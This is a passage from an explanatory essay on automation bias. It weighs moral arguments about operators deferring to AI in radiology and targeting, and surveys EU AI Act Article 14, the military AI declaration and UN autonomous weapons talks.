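Jovchevski and colleagues want this friction for a moral reason as well as a practical one. They start from the objection that autonomous weapons cannot appreciate the worth of a human life, so letting them decide to kill fails to respect the people they may kill. Many people want a human to approve other decisions with grave consequences for the same reason. The human is there to exercise moral judgement and must be able to justify the decision to those it affects.

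They argue that this justification has to refer to the case at hand. Someone who saw evidence that the machine was wrong but followed it anyway can say only that it has usually been reliable. That is a reason to trust the machine, but it does not justify killing this person or refusing treatment to this patient. They conclude that a mistake made through such deference is more troubling than the same mistake by a fully autonomous system, because someone was supposed to exercise judgement and did not.

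Jovchevski and colleagues also argue that deference can undermine the operator's autonomy. In their example, a radiologist believes that a lung nodule is probably not benign because it has irregular, spiky edges and the patient has smoked heavily. The radiologist nevertheless discharges the patient because the system classed the nodule as benign, and so acts against his or her own belief. They concede that this argument does not cover a radiologist who is unsure and sincerely trusts the system more.

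The argument about justification implies, though not in these words, that deference can be wrong even when it raises accuracy, because whether the operator has given a proper reason does not depend on how often the machine is right. This objection applies only when the operator defers after seeing contrary evidence.

If following the system would save 20 more patients in every 1,000, few patients would want their doctor to reason independently instead. A machine's record is also evidence about the case at hand. Suppose a system reads a nodule as benign and a radiologist objects because its edges are spiky. If the system has been right in nine out of ten such disagreements over similar nodules, that record is a reason to think the nodule is benign, just as the spiky edges are a reason to think it is not.

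Jovchevski and colleagues partly answer this by accepting that an operator may follow the machine after critical reflection. A doctor could weigh the edges of the nodule, the patient's history and the system's record on similar nodules, and then accept the system's reading. On that interpretation, the duty requires operators to consider the evidence but not to reach an independent conclusion, and it seldom conflicts with accuracy. The duty still rules out accepting recommendations without thinking, even if doing so would produce slightly better results. It is much harder to defend when taking a second to think would lead to deaths, as it might during a missile attack.

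### Rules that name automation bias

The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that helps human overseers stay aware that they may accept the output automatically or rely on it too much. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output, disregard it and stop the system. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

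Article 14 does not apply yet. This year the EU postponed the start of sections 1 to 3 of chapter III of the Act, which include Article 14, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as employment, credit and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU delayed the rules partly because the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies can use to demonstrate compliance. By October the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

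The main text for armed forces is the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), which is not legally binding. Kahn and colleagues report that nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. It urges states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its capabilities and limits, partly "to mitigate the risk of automation bias".

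Governments have also discussed automation bias in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft from December 2025, stated that countries should take measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". An earlier version used the words "detect, correct or mitigate". Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, called the bias a threat to meaningful human control.

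The draft defines an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system that recommends targets for a person to approve, as Maven and Lavender reportedly did, seems to fall outside this definition, although automation bias is most likely with such systems. The bias could also affect the people who decide where to use a weapon that meets the definition and whether to shut it down.

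The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial transcript, records Austria's delegate complaining about deleted paragraphs and last-minute changes, so the final wording may differ from the December wording. In November the conference failed to agree to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opponents including the United States and Russia blocked the agreement. The experts will instead draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether it should be binding.

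### Does awareness reduce the bias?

Article 14 assumes that people who know about automation bias will resist it better. The tests of accountability, prior commitment, displays and explanations do not support or refute this, because none compared people who had learned about the bias with people who had not.

Knowing that a machine can fail is not enough. Skitka's students knew that their aid could be wrong, but they still followed most of its wrong instructions. Knowing about one's own tendency to over-rely on machines might work better, or people might assume that the tendency affects only others. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) lists a study that, according to its title, found that warnings about AI error make people less likely to acquire an AI's bias, but that study seems to concern people picking up a machine's prejudices,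 which is a different problem.

If awareness works by making people more sceptical, it will probably also make them reject more correct advice. Beck's sceptical workers missed fewer of the AI's errors but rejected more of its correct figures. A hospital or insurer could measure this by briefing a randomly chosen half of its staff about automation bias, then comparing how often each half followed wrong advice and rejected right advice. It would need to repeat the comparison some months later, because staff may soon forget the warning and go back to trusting a machine that is nearly always right.
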